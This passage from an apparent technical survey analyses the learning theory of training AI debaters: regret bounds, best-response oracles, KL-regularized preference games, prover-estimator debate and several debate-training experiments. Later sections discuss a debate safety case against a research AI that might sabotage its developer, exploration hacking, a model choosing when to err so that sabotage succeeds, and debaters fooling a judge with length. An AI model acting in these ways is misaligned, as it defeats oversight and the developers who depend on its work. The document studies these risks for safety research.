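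The logarithm helps less if a debate has several turns. A debater who speaks second needs a plan that names a reply to each of $10^{470}$ possible statements. There are so many such plans that even the logarithm of their number exceeds $10^{470}$. If the learner considers only plans that a network in the earlier million-weight class can carry out, the bound is about $2\times10^9$ rounds, but the guarantee covers only opponents restricted in the same way.

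### Why a best-response oracle is not enough

Hedge has to update $10^{470}$ weights in every round, so a practical algorithm would need a shortcut. One option is a best-response oracle, which returns the best move against any given mixture of opponent moves. Training a language model against a fixed set of opposing statements roughly approximates such an oracle.

In supervised learning, such a procedure is sufficient, because it finds the rule that best fits the data and about $\log N$ examples are enough. Hazan and Koren prove that in games, even if every call to the oracle takes constant time, an algorithm needs a total running time of about $\sqrt N$, up to logarithms, to guarantee an average regret below $1/16$ or to find the value of a zero-sum game to within $1/4$. They also give an algorithm that reaches an $\varepsilon$-equilibrium in time $\sqrt N/\varepsilon^2$, so the dependence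 on $N$ is tight up to logarithms. Without the oracle, the time would be proportional to $N$. For 100-token statements, $\sqrt N$ is $10^{235}$.

The theorem bounds running time, though later papers sometimes quote it as a lower bound of $\sqrt N$ on regret. The two statements agree for an algorithm that spends little time on each round, because an average regret of $1/16$ over roughly $\sqrt N$ rounds gives total regret of order $\sqrt N$.

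The proof uses a hill-climbing game. Each of the $N$ moves is a string of bits with a height, and two strings are neighbors if they differ in one bit. Every string except one, the peak, has a higher neighbor. Each player names a string, and the player who names the higher one wins. If both name the peak, the payoff is $1/4$ if the peak's height is even and $3/4$ if it is odd. In equilibrium both players name the peak, so anyone who knows the game's value to within $1/4$ knows whether that height is even.

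To beat a mixture of strings for certain, a player only has to name a string slightly higher than all of them. The oracle can therefore always answer with a neighbor of a string it just received, and the learner climbs one step per call. Aldous and later Aaronson showed that for some hills, no method can determine whether the peak is even or odd by checking fewer than about $\sqrt N$ heights. A debater could face the same problem if each new argument were just good enough to defeat the previous ones.

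Knowing that similar moves have similar payoffs doesn't help enough. Hazan and Koren extend the result to moves that are points in a $d$-dimensional cube, with payoffs that change no faster than the distance between points, and the running time is still exponential in $d$. Their paper states the result for any average regret below $1/2$, but the payoffs in the proof never exceed $1/\sqrt d$, so the proof only supports a threshold of that order.

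### Adding noise to the totals

A learner that always plays the best response to the opponent's past moves can earn far less than it would by repeating a single move. Suppose move A earns 0.5 in the first round and move B earns nothing. After that, B earns 1 in even rounds, A earns 1 in odd rounds, and the other move earns nothing. From the second round on, the learner plays the move with the higher total so far, which always earns 0 in that round. After 1,000 rounds, the learner has earned at most 0.5, while repeating either move would have earned about 500.

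*Playing Large Games with Oracles and AI Debate* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2023) proposes a stronger oracle that also accepts random perturbations. This oracle makes Kalai and Vempala's older follow-the-perturbed-leader algorithm usable in games with huge numbers of moves. The learner draws an independent random bonus for each of the $N$ moves, adds it to the move's total payoff and plays the move with the highest sum. Against an opponent who adapts, the learner draws new bonuses in every round. Expected regret is of order $\sqrt{T\ln N}$, with one oracle call per round.

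To see why, let the bonuses follow an exponential distribution with mean $1/\eta$. A player who could add the current round's payoffs before choosing would fall short of the best fixed move by at most the largest bonus, about $\ln N/\eta$. The real learner chooses without those payoffs, which matters only if they would change its choice. The leading move stays ahead if its bonus is at least 1 more than it needed to take the lead, which has probability at least $e^{-\eta}$. The choice therefore changes with probability at most about $\eta$ per round. Adding the two losses over $T$ rounds gives $\ln N/\eta+\eta T$, or $2\sqrt{T\ln N}$ for the best $\eta$.

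The random bonuses have to differ between any two moves that might have the highest sum, because adding the same bonus to every move would change nothing. This is difficult with $10^{470}$ moves. A computer can generate the bonus for any one statement when needed, but the oracle has to find the statement with the highest sum, and the bonuses follow no pattern that could guide the search.

Independent bonuses also favor nonsense. Suppose $10^{100}$ of the possible texts make sense and win half the time, while the rest always lose. With $T=216{,}000$ and $\eta=\sqrt{\ln N/T}$, the largest bonus is about 15,300 among nonsense texts and 3,300 among sensible ones. The learner would produce nonsense for about the first 24,000 rounds. The regret bound allows for this, but it makes the method impractical for training a debater.

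A language model might supply more useful noise. If the bonuses come from a Gumbel distribution, the perturbed leader is move $i$ with probability proportional to $e^{\eta G_i}$, as in Hedge. An oracle that accepts noise is then equivalent to a way of sampling whole statements with these probabilities. Ordinary sampling from a language model is also random, but its probabilities reflect the model's next-token predictions, not how well a statement would have done against past opponents.

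Suppose one could train the model to produce statement $i$ with probability proportional to $\pi_0(i)\,e^{\eta G_i}$, where $\pi_0$ is the model before training. This rule is Hedge with unequal starting weights, and the same proof holds with $\ln N$ replaced by $\ln(1/\pi_0(i^\star))$ for the best statement $i^\star$. If the original model gives each token of that statement a probability of 0.3, the logarithm is about 120 instead of 1,082, and the number of rounds falls from 216,000 to 24,000.

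*Oracle-Efficient Online Learning and Auction Design* (Dudík, Haghtalab and colleagues, 2016) gives conditions under which an ordinary best-response oracle is enough to achieve low regret. The learner adds a few invented opponent moves to the real history and gives each a random weight, so the same few random weights add noise to the payoffs of all its own moves. Suppose there are $m$ invented moves, any two of the learner's moves get different payoffs against at least one of them, and the smallest nonzero difference is $\delta$. Regret after $T$ rounds is then of order $m\sqrt T/\delta$. This would be easy to imitate with language models by training a debater against a randomly weighted set of made-up opponents.

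The condition is harder to meet. With a judge who only says "win" or "loss", $\delta=1$, but telling $10^{470}$ statements apart takes at least 1,561 replies, and the bound requires about $10^9$ rounds. If the judge gives probabilities, those for two paraphrases may differ by so little that the bound becomes useless.

### A debate experiment with noise

Chen and colleagues also tested whether noise helps in debates between language models. They used 100 questions from the easier part of QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about long texts. GPT-3.5 played both debaters and the judge, and only the debaters could read the text. One debater defended the correct answer, and the other defended the most tempting wrong one. The debate lasted up to five rounds, and after each round the judge gave a probability for each answer.

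| Setting | How debaters choose tokens | What debaters see of the judge's probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Control | always the most likely token | exact |
| Reward noise | always the most likely token | random error with standard deviation 0.2, separate for each debater |
| Debater sampling | sampled at temperature 0.8 | exact |
| Combined | sampled at temperature 0.8 | random error, as above |

The judge chose the correct answer more often in all three noisy settings than in the control. In the combined setting, this improvement was significant in a one-tailed test ($p=0.045$), and there were also fewer debates in which the judge failed to answer ($p=0.035$). If the test compared two independent sets of 100 debates, the improvement in correct answers was at most about 12 percentage points.

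This is weak evidence. The three settings are noisy, and correcting for multiple comparisons would raise the first $p$-value to about 0.13. The experiment also differs from the theorem in important ways, because the debaters did not accumulate payoffs over many debates, and an error in the judge's probability is a single number rather than a separate bonus for every possible statement. We can also infer little about exploitability from a judge's accuracy unless the debate protocol has an honest equilibrium.

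### A few good moves among many

Most of the $10^{470}$ texts are gibberish, and a learner might need far fewer rounds if it could ignore them. In the hidden game problem, which Buzaglo, Golowich and Hazan (2025), in *The Hidden Game Problem*, introduced, each player has an unknown set $R$ of $r$ good moves. A player's payoff matrix has the form

$$A=A_0+\rho A_1,\qquad 0<\rho<1,$$

where $A_0$ is 1 in the rows of $R$ and 0 elsewhere, and $A_1$ is any matrix with entries between 0 and 1. A good move always earns at least 1, and any other move earns at most $\rho$, whatever the opponent does.

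The aim is low swap regret. Swap regret measures how much a player could have gained by replacing its moves according to a fixed rule, such as "whenever you played $a$, play $b$ instead, and whenever you played $c$, play $d$". If all players have low swap regret, play approaches a correlated equilibrium, which matters mainly in games that aren't zero-sum. In a zero-sum debate, low ordinary regret is enough.

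The basic algorithm keeps a short list $S$ of moves, starting with an arbitrary one:

1. For each move $i$ on the list, it asks the oracle for the best reply to the rounds since the last change to the list, weighted by how likely the learner was to play $i$ in each.
2. It adds any new replies to the list.
3. If the list has changed, it restarts a standard swap-regret algorithm on the longer list.
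4. It plays the move this algorithm suggests and updates it with the payoffs of the moves on the list.

A good move earns at least 1 in every round, so the oracle never returns a move from outside $R$. Apart from the starting move, the list therefore contains only good moves, and it can grow at most $r$ times. While it isn't growing, it already contains the best replacement for each of its moves, so low swap regret on the list means low swap regret among all $N$ moves. The standard algorithm has swap regret of order $\sqrt{Tr\log r}$, and multiplying by $r$ phases gives

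$$\sqrt{T\,r^3\log r}.$$

The phases share the $T$ rounds between them, so a more careful sum would give $r^2$ instead of $r^3$.

As printed, though, the algorithm stops adding moves after the first $\log T$ rounds, and the proof doesn't cover the long phase that follows. With a million rounds, the list of moves is final after about 20 rounds. If one good move is best during those rounds and another is best from then on, the second may never get onto the list. Letting the list grow while it is shorter than $T$ would seem to fix this, since the list never reaches that limit in a hidden game with $r\le T$.

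Buzaglo and colleagues also give a combined algorithm that keeps ordinary regret at $\sqrt{T\log N}$ when there is no hidden set. It runs follow-the-perturbed-leader on all $N$ moves alongside the short list, and a third learner sets the weight on each. Unlike the basic algorithm, it needs the oracle that accepts noise.

The dominance assumption fits debate poorly because it can't hold for both sides of a zero-sum game. When both debaters make bad statements, one of them still has to win. Suppose the debaters' scores always add up to 1, a good statement always earns the first debater at least $g_1$ and the second at least $g_2$, and a bad statement always earns its speaker less than that. If both make good statements, their scores add up to at least $g_1+g_2$, so $g_1+g_2$ can't exceed 1. If both make bad statements, their scores add up to less than $g_1+g_2$, and therefore to less than 1,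 which contradicts the assumption that they always add up to 1.

The proof works even without dominance, as long as $R$ contains every move the oracle might return. A zero-sum debate can satisfy this weaker condition, but $R$ must then include the best reply to every mixture of statements the opponent might make. If each of a billion claims has its own best rebuttal, $r$ is at least a billion. Buzaglo and colleagues acknowledge that their condition may be too restrictive in other domains and suggest letting the set of good moves depend on the opponent's action.

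### Littlestone dimension

A game can be simple even if no small set of moves is best. In the hider-and-seeker game with $N$ boxes instead of three, all boxes are equally good, so there is no hidden set. But a hider who chooses uniformly at random from any ten boxes loses at most 10% of the time, however large $N$ is.

The Littlestone dimension measures this kind of simplicity in games where each move either wins or loses. It is defined using complete binary trees with an opponent move at each branching point, where one branch stands for a win against that move and the other for a loss. The dimension is the largest depth $d$ at which some tree has, for each of its $2^d$ paths, a learner move that produces exactly the wins and losses on that path. It is at most $\log_2N$, or 1,560 for the one-statement debate, and it can be much smaller. In the box game it is 1, because no seeker move wins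 against two different hiding places.

Some condition of this kind is necessary when there are infinitely many moves. If two players each name a whole number and the larger one wins, the dimension is infinite, and there isn't even an approximate equilibrium, because the opponent can always name a larger number.

Daskalakis and Golowich (2021) prove in *Fast Rates for Nonparametric Online Learning* that if both players in a two-player game of dimension $d$ use the paper's algorithm, each can keep its regret over $T$ rounds to the order of $d^{3/4}T^{1/4}$, up to logarithms. An average regret of 0.05 then takes about $54d$ rounds, compared with $400d$ for regret of order $\sqrt{dT}$, ignoring constants. The players must see what each of their moves would have earned. The method also relies on Littlestone's Standard Optimal Algorithm, which repeatedly computes the dimension of parts of the class,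 and computing this dimension is intractable in general, even for finite classes.

Assos, Attias and colleagues (2023), in *Online Learning and Solving Infinite Games with an ERM Oracle*, use only best-response calls. Their method is a version of the double oracle algorithm, which was already popular in practice. Each player keeps a short list of moves. The algorithm solves the small game between the two lists, finds a best response to one side's solution, adds it to the other side's list and repeats. In the box game, the method reaches an exploitability of 0.1 once both lists contain about ten boxes.

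The general upper bound on the number of iterations is much worse, at $C^{d/\varepsilon^2}$ for a constant $C$. When $\varepsilon=0.1$, the exponent is 100 even for $d=1$. Assos and colleagues point out that the algorithm often stops far earlier, and they argue that theory should start from oracles that exist in practice.

Later work has reduced the number of oracle calls, but not the regret. Attias, Hanneke and Ramaswami (2026), in *Regret-Oracle Complexity Tradeoffs in Agnostic Online Learning*, study the related problem of predicting yes-or-no labels that an adversary chooses. Their method reduces the number of calls from as many as $T^{2^{O(d)}}$ to about $T^{v+1}$, where $v$ is the VC dimension, which never exceeds $d$ and can be far smaller. Regret remains of order $\sqrt{T\,2^{O(d)}}$, and an exponential dependence on $d$ is unavoidable for learners that can access the class only through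 such an oracle.

### Staying close to a reference model

Developers who train language models on human preferences usually penalize the model for moving away from a reference model $\pi_0$, its version before this training. Ye, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *Online Iterative Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with General Preference Model*, study this as a game. Two models answer the same prompt, and $P^\star(a,b)$ is the probability that a judge prefers answer $a$ to answer $b$. Leaving out the prompt, the first model maximizes and the second minimizes

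$$J(\pi^1,\pi^2)=\mathbb E\big[P^\star(a,b)\big]-\frac1\eta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi^1\|\pi_0)+\frac1\eta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi^2\|\pi_0).$$

The KL divergence is the average logarithm of the ratio between a model's probabilities and the reference model's. A small $\eta$ means a strong penalty. Both models choose only answers that $\pi_0$ can produce, and there is a unique equilibrium, in which they use the same policy:

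$$\pi_\star(a)\ \propto\ \pi_0(a)\,e^{\eta P^\star(a,\pi_\star)},$$

where $P^\star(a,\pi_\star)$ is the probability that $a$ beats an answer drawn from $\pi_\star$.

The equilibrium with the penalty can be far from the equilibrium without it. Suppose there are two answers, A and B, and the judge prefers A 80% of the time. Without the penalty, both models always answer A at equilibrium. With the penalty, if the reference model gives A a probability of 1% and $\eta=10$, the equilibrium probability of A is only 17%. An opponent who always answers A would then win 75% of the time, so exploitability in the original game is about 0.5.

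Any answer $a$ beats the penalized equilibrium with probability at most $\frac12+\frac1\eta\ln\frac1{\pi_0(a)}$. For a statement with $\ln\frac1{\pi_0(a)}=120$, as in the earlier example, $\eta$ must be 2,400 to limit its advantage over one half to 0.05.

In return, the sample bounds do not contain $N$. Ye and colleagues assume realizability for a finite class $\mathcal P$ of candidate preference functions. If it learns from $n$ comparisons collected in advance, it keeps all candidates that fit the data well and chooses the policy with the best worst case among them. With probability at least $1-\delta$, that policy is within

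$$4\sqrt{\frac{2\,\mathcal C\,\log(|\mathcal P|/\delta)}{n}}$$

of the equilibrium value against a best response. The coverage coefficient $\mathcal C$ compares the squared average error of a candidate when one side plays the equilibrium policy and the other plays anything with the candidate's mean squared error on the data. The error here is the difference from the best-fitting candidate. For the class of million-weight networks, a gap of 0.1 takes about $3.5\times10^{10}\,\mathcal C$ comparisons.

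$\mathcal C$ may be enormous. Ye and colleagues cite a training run in which answers became on average more than $e^{25}$ times as likely as they were under the initial model, and they measured a KL divergence of 456 between two small Gemma models. They conclude that coverage probably fails in realistic cases. These figures can overstate the problem, because $\mathcal C$ depends only on errors that candidates in $\mathcal P$ can make. If all candidates use the same few features, the data need only cover those features.

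The ratios also matter for computation. According to *Smoothed Online Learning is as Easy as Statistical Learning* (2022), if an opponent never plays a move with more than $1/\sigma$ times its probability under a fixed distribution, regret can grow with just $\log(1/\sigma)$. But an algorithm that relies on a best-fit oracle takes about $1/\sqrt\sigma$ steps in the worst case, which is about 270,000 at a ratio of $e^{25}$ and $10^{99}$ at $e^{456}$.

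Collecting new comparisons during training replaces the coverage assumption with a bound on how much candidates that fit the past comparisons can still disagree on new ones. This is measured by the eluder coefficient $d$, a relative of the eluder dimension. In the online algorithm of Ye and colleagues, the main model plays the equilibrium of the best-fitting candidate, and the algorithm chooses a second model to produce answers on which the remaining candidates disagree most. About $72\,d^2\log(|\mathcal P|/\delta)/\varepsilon^2$ comparisons are enough, up to another logarithmic factor.

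In their experiments, they sampled four answers from the main model, ran a small tournament among them, and used the winner as the second model's answer. After three rounds of training, a separate preference model favored the resulting 7-billion-parameter model over an offline version in 78% of comparisons. This win rate measures success against one fixed opponent rather than exploitability.

The theorems assume a procedure that computes the equilibrium for any candidate. *Proximal Point Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) proves that in policy-gradient self-play, the current policies, rather than their average, can approach the equilibrium. An extra penalty for moving away from a changing policy removes the need for a strong penalty for moving away from the original reference.

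The penalty can also speed up learning. *Offline Two-Player Zero-Sum Markov Games with KL Regularization* (2026) proves an error of order $1/n$ instead of $1/\sqrt n$ if the data cover each player's equilibrium policy paired with any policy of the other. For learning during play, *Provably Efficient Regularized Online RLHF with Generalized Bilinear Preferences* (2026) cites a logarithmic regret bound for KL-regularized zero-sum Markov games.

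With a penalty, a small error in the estimated preferences changes the policy only slightly, and a slight change near the optimum loses very little. In the two-answer example, a learner that overestimates A's advantage by 0.02 loses about 0.0003 in the penalized game, and halving the error would quarter the loss. Since estimation errors shrink like $1/\sqrt n$, the loss shrinks like $\eta/n$.

This fast rate applies to the penalized game. Getting close to the original equilibrium requires weakening the penalty, which makes $\eta/n$ larger. If the best statement has $\ln(1/\pi_0)=L$, the two errors together are of order $L/\eta+\eta/n$. The best $\eta$ is $\sqrt{Ln}$, giving a total of $2\sqrt{L/n}$, so the error in the original game again shrinks only like $1/\sqrt n$.

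## What the theory says about training debaters

AI debate has simple rules and everything said is visible, which helps it meet some of the assumptions behind these guarantees. But its value function can be extremely hard to represent, and no theorem shows that training finds an equilibrium.

### The transcript as the state

Kovařík and Carey (2019), in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, model debate as a game with two phases. Both debaters see the question and the relevant facts, and each picks an answer without seeing the other's. They then take turns making arguments until a judge divides the reward. After answering, both debaters know everything that affects the payoff, so the second phase is a game tree with perfect information, in which each transcript is a state with a definite value under optimal play.

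The debaters choose their answers simultaneously, so information is hidden for only that move. For each pair of answers, they can look ahead to the value of the argument that would follow, and these values form a payoff matrix. Methods for Markov games can solve this matrix.

Private knowledge causes more trouble. Kovařík and Carey describe an extension in which each debater privately observes only part of the world, such as what a person would like to eat. The value of a statement then depends on the opponent's policy, as in the guessing game. Many current models reason privately before each statement, but this need not have the same effect. If both sides know the same facts and the payoff depends only on the visible transcript, the transcript's value under optimal play does not depend on what either side has written in private.

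### What the function class must contain

Realizability requires the class to contain the function that gives every transcript's value under optimal play. In a well-designed debate, the honest answer wins under optimal play. Kovařík and Carey prove this for a toy version in which each argument reveals one fact and the question depends on no more facts than each debater has turns. If the honest answer wins under optimal play, the value of a transcript that contains only a debater's answer shows whether that answer is right. A class that satisfies realizability must therefore contain a function that separates right answers from wrong ones on every question debated.

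Later transcripts can be even harder to evaluate than the question. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) discusses a debate about whether a large number is prime, which a fast test can answer without finding any factors. Suppose the number is the product of two 1,024-bit primes, and a dishonest debater claims that it is prime. The debater splits the possible factors into two ranges, claims that neither contains a factor, and lets its opponent choose which range to examine. The debate then repeats these steps within the chosen range. An optimal opponent wins by always choosing the range that contains the smaller factor, so a function that correctly values these choices would reveal that factor after about 1,024 halvings. No known polynomial-time algorithm can factor large numbers on an ordinary computer, so a network of manageable size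 probably can't represent this value function.

This is an example of the obfuscated arguments problem, in which both debaters know that an argument contains a flaw but neither can find it. Training a network to predict the outcomes of debates between players of limited ability would not help here, because the dishonest debater would almost always win and an accurate prediction would favor the wrong answer.

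Bellman completeness may be unnecessary for debate. Only the final verdict is random, so a learner doesn't need the helper class that corrects for random transitions. Realizability would still have to cover the values of induced policies, and the learner would still have to explore and search among possible statements.

### Prover-estimator debate

Brown-Cohen and colleagues change the rules so that an honest player doesn't have to find a hidden flaw. A prover first answers a yes-or-no question, and an estimator states the probability that the answer is yes. The prover earns a small reward in proportion to the probability that the estimator gives to its answer. Each round then has four steps:

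1. The prover says whether the estimator's probability for the current claim is too high, about right or too low.
2. It splits the claim into $q$ subclaims.
3. The estimator gives a joint probability distribution over which subclaims are true. A random draw from this distribution determines whether the current claim comes out true, and the prover gains or loses according to whether it named the right direction in step 1.
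4. The prover picks one subclaim for the next round.

After $d$ levels, human judgment replaces the estimator's probabilities. The game is zero-sum, and later rounds carry larger rewards. If one of $q$ subclaims is false and neither player can tell which, the estimator can give each a $1/q$ probability of being false. The prover is then unlikely to pick a subclaim where this estimate is far off.

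The price is a condition called stability. Let $z$ be the true answers to the subclaims, and let $M(z)$ be the resulting answer to the claim above them. The decomposition is $\rho$-stable at that claim if, for every $\epsilon>0$ and every distribution over answers $z'$ in which each individual answer is wrong with probability at most $\epsilon$,

$$\Pr\big[M(z')\ne M(z)\big]\le\rho\,\epsilon .$$

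An earlier preprint defined stability with conditional probabilities, which led to an error in its main theorem. The July 2026 version corrects the error by limiting each subclaim's marginal probability of being wrong. If a claim needs all $q$ of its subclaims to be true, and they are, then $\rho=q$, because the probabilities of errors that never coincide add up. If it needs only two out of three, and all three are true, then $\rho=1.5$, because a wrong result requires two errors.

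In the main theorem, $\mathcal A$ is an arbitrary set of prover strategies, and each question $x$ has $n$ bits and is drawn from a fixed distribution. The correct answer is $L(x)$, and the prover's payoff is $V^{A,B}(x)$.

- **Completeness.** Suppose that one strategy in $\mathcal A$ correctly answers the question and every subclaim with probability at least $1-\gamma$ over questions, and that its decomposition is $\rho$-stable with the same probability. Then some prover strategy in $\mathcal A$ has an expected payoff of at least $1/\rho^{d+1}$ against every estimator, on at least a fraction $1-2\gamma$ of questions.
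- **Soundness.** For every prover strategy $A$ in $\mathcal A$ and every $\eta>0$, there is an estimator $B$ with

$$\mathbb E\big[V^{A,B}(x)\big]\le\frac{\Pr[A(x)=L(x)]}{\rho^{d+1}}+\eta .$$

This estimator is a circuit of size $O(q\,2^{3q}\,n\,d^2/\eta^2)$ that can call a strategy from $\mathcal A$ at each gate. Soundness doesn't require stability, so the protocol may reject a correct but unstable argument and still protect against false ones.

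A second theorem concerns equilibria in which the prover commits to a strategy first and the estimator then responds. In an $\alpha$-approximate prover-leading Stackelberg equilibrium, the estimator's response to any prover strategy is within $\alpha$ of the best one, and the prover is within $\alpha$ of its best payoff given those responses. Set $\eta=\epsilon/\rho^{d+1}$, let $\alpha$ be smaller than this, and suppose the two conditions for completeness each hold with probability at least $1-\epsilon/\rho^{d+1}$. Then in every such equilibrium,

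$$\Pr[A(x)=L(x)]>1-5\epsilon .$$

In the proof, a prover that is wrong with probability $\gamma$ earns at most $(1-\gamma)/\rho^{d+1}+\eta+\alpha$, while an honest one could earn at least $(1-2\epsilon)/\rho^{d+1}$. At equilibrium, switching to honesty can raise the prover's payoff by at most $\alpha$, so $\gamma<5\epsilon$. The constant 5 may need to be somewhat larger, because the proof allows a loss of about 1 on the exceptional questions, and losses from several rounds can add up to more than that.

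### The size of the estimator

Suppose questions have 1,000 bits and the debate has five levels, with three subclaims per claim and $\rho=1.5$. For 95% accuracy, $\epsilon=0.01$ and $\eta\approx0.0009$. Ignoring constants, the estimator's circuit has about $5\times10^{13}$ gates, while the full tree of subclaims has only $3^5=243$ leaves. Checking the whole tree would take far less computation in a game this small. For fixed $\epsilon$, the circuit grows roughly like $\rho^{2d}$ and the tree like $q^d$, so the theorem guarantees a saving in computation only for very deep trees with $\rho<\sqrt q$. A trained estimator might need far fewer gates, since the formula is only an upper bound.

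The theorem also requires the two players to have different strategy classes, because the estimator must be able to call the prover's strategies many times. It gives no guarantee when a single network of fixed size plays both roles. As with other restricted classes, the order in which the players commit can matter.

The debate also departs from the earlier theory because the prover lacks perfect recall. At the last level, it must state parts of its underlying proof without seeing the rest of the debate, so that it can't adapt them to what has been said. The proof that low regret leads to equilibrium relies on perfect recall.

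### Gradient descent in the proof

The soundness proof uses online gradient descent to construct an estimator, not to train a debater. It fixes the prover's strategy and starts with an estimator that gives every combination of answers the same probability. Whenever some test built from the prover's strategy can distinguish these probabilities from the true answers by at least $\delta$, the proof adjusts the estimator with a gradient step. By the regret bound for gradient descent, no such test is left after $O(2^q/\delta^2)$ steps. Each step adds $O(2^q)$ gates, so the resulting circuit is small enough.

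As Brown-Cohen and colleagues say, this algorithm "cannot be run". Each step requires the true answers, which may take exponential computation to find. The regret bound shows that an estimator of limited size exists, but not that a network can learn to play like one from sampled debates. For training, they rely on methods that converge to Stackelberg equilibria, and they recommend several estimator updates for every prover update. They do not prove that this procedure converges for neural networks.

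The soundness theorem does offer a partial check after training. If the estimator is within $\alpha$ of the best estimator in its class against the final prover, and the prover's average payoff is $v$, rearranging the inequality gives

$$\Pr[A(x)=L(x)]\ \ge\ \rho^{d+1}(v-\eta-\alpha).$$

The prover need not have converged, but the factor $\rho^{d+1}$ magnifies any weakness in the estimator. With five levels and $\rho=1.5$, an estimator that falls short by 0.01 lowers the bound on accuracy by 11 percentage points. With 20 levels, the factor is about 5,000, and a shortfall of 0.0002 makes the bound useless. Training more estimators against the same prover can reveal a shortfall but, as with trained exploiters, can't rule one out.

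### Convergence in the debate safety case

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe in a particular setting. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau et al., 2025) outlines one for an AI system that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage it. The argument has four parts: training reaches an approximate global equilibrium of the debate game, the system rarely makes mistakes at such an equilibrium, continued training keeps the error rate low during use, and the setting can tolerate the remaining errors.

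The second part relies on a theorem like that of Brown-Cohen and colleagues, and it holds only if the first part does. To support the first part, a developer would have to show that efficient equilibrium strategies exist, that training has reached a local equilibrium, and that this local equilibrium is also an approximate global one. Diminishing returns from further training are evidence of a local equilibrium. For the last step, Buhl and colleagues point out that equilibria of tabular Stackelberg games can be computed in linear time. They call this weak evidence and add that "our game is not tabular".

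Buhl and colleagues have no good evidence that gradient descent avoids bad local optima. In the three-box game, the seeker's gradient was zero at a poor strategy, so it would have looked converged by the test of diminishing returns. They worry more about exploration hacking, in which a model avoids trying certain successful strategies so that training won't reinforce them. For example, a critic might never use a certain counterargument, to keep people from learning about it. Optimism about uncertain options doesn't solve this, because the theorems assume that the learner follows its exploration rule. They suggest training the estimator further while the prover stays fixed, or using interpretability methods to find unexplored options, but they don't yet know how to guarantee exploration.

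The UK AI Security Institute's *Learning Theory* agenda lists related open problems, including whether learning theory can be used to detect that a model is at a local minimum, and whether some learning rate guarantees that debate training converges to an honest equilibrium.

### When a model chooses its errors

Even at equilibrium, the theorem bounds only the average error over a distribution of questions. The alignment team at UK AISI points out that learning theory usually treats the remaining failures as random, but in the worst case an advanced model controls which questions they occur on.

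Suppose an agent takes 1,000 actions per run with an error rate of 1%, and sabotage requires 20 errors in a single run. If errors are independent, about 0.3% of runs contain at least 20. But a model that chooses when to err could make 20 errors in every second run and none in the others. Its average error rate would still be 1%, but it would succeed at sabotage in half of its runs.

Buhl and colleagues therefore assume that every remaining error is as harmful as possible and restrict their argument to low-stakes settings, where harm requires many bad actions. The agent works in an offline data center that is reset after each run, and its final paper has to pass several debates. Resets keep errors from accumulating across runs but don't stop them from clustering within one, so a calculation based on the expected number of errors isn't enough. Errors in repeated debates can also be correlated.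 If each debate misses a false paper 1% of the time, three independent debates would all miss it once in a million times, but if all three miss the same papers, the rate stays at 1%.

### Trained and optimized debaters

The first results from training language models to debate were encouraging. Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024), in *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, found that judges answered reading questions more accurately when the debaters had been trained to win. Training a single model to persuade the judge without an opponent did not improve accuracy.

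Three studies from 2026 show more of what can go wrong. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou tried prover-estimator debate with small models. The research group Arcadia Alignment selected among many samples instead of training. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues trained a much more capable model to propose and criticize solutions.

| | Guan and Hou | Arcadia Alignment, main experiments | Kenton and colleagues |
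|---|---|---|---|
| Debaters | Llama, 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters | Claude Sonnet 4.6, without reasoning | a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model |
| Judge | GPT-5 mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash | Qwen3.6-35B | Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite |
| Tasks | questions about long texts | 28 programming, proof and grid-puzzle problems | competition-style mathematics |
| Optimization | reinforcement learning for the prover, supervised learning for the estimator | choosing the best of up to 20 samples | reinforcement learning of one model in both roles |

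In Guan and Hou's experiments, the prover seems to have learned hardly anything, although they conclude that their agents converged to degenerate strategies that exploit the estimator or carry no information. The prover's policy stayed almost as close to the original model as it was at the start, and its average reward was mostly negative. The estimator's accuracy hovered around 0.6. In a sample debate from the 3-billion-parameter model, the subclaims had little to do with the claims they were meant to support, and the estimator's probabilities were close to 0.5.

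The main run lasted up to 100 iterations and updated the prover only every fifth iteration, so at most 20 times. Even the largest model, which took four days to train for 120 iterations, showed no clear improvement. Optimization therefore failed, partly because the rewards were noisy. Representation probably failed too, since a model that can't write relevant subclaims doesn't meet the conditions for completeness. The protocol is supposed to give low rewards to a prover that can't support its claims, so the low rewards aren't evidence against it. Guan and Hou agree that they haven't refuted the protocol. They used shallow trees and didn't measure obfuscation.

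Arcadia Alignment's method largely avoids the optimization problem. For each question, the researchers sampled 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution and, in some experiments, 20 rebuttals of each critique. The judge scored every combination, so the researchers could calculate what happens when either side picks its best option. When the proposer picked its best option and there was no critic, the programming solutions won more often but were correct less often. This failure comes from the protocol, because a weak judge rewarded incorrect solutions.

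Adding a critic fixed this, and accuracy rose. But letting the critic pick the best of ten critiques made no significant difference on average. A follow-up analysis attributed most of the benefit of extra critiques to averaging the judge's scores over them. This fits the finding in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) that a critic helps only if it can tell right answers from wrong ones better than the judge can alone.

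An example from Arcadia Alignment shows why a more convincing critique need not be a better one. A program used a wrong formula for the average length of a random walk that visits every point of a network. A weak critique did not identify the error, and the judge gave the program a 59% chance of being correct. The strongest critique lowered this to zero by testing a network with one center and two endpoints. It gave the answer as 4, whereas the formula gives 6. The critique was right to reject the program, but its own arithmetic was also wrong. The walk takes one step to reach the first endpoint and four more on average to reach the other, so the answer is 5.

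The null result for critics is based on a small number of questions and noisy estimates. It also may not extend to reinforcement learning. Choosing the best of ten samples can make an answer at most ten times as likely, while reinforcement learning can change its probability far more and can carry a trick for fooling the judge from one question to the next.

In early experiments without a word limit, Kenton and colleagues found that the critic wrote longer and longer critiques and won on almost every question, because the judge favored length. The optimization succeeded, but the game rewarded the wrong behavior. With limits of up to 150 words, debate reached a peak accuracy of 74.7%, compared with 72.6% for training against the judge without a critic and 77.3% for training on the correct answers. Debate peaked only about two points higher than training without a critic, but its accuracy held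 up through many training steps, while accuracy without a critic declined after its peak as the model learned to fool the judge.

As in the earlier debate experiment with noise, accuracy is weak evidence of how close the debaters were to equilibrium. The word limit also rules out valid criticisms that need more than 150 words. Kenton and colleagues consider it an open problem to balance the game without restricting the critic in this way.
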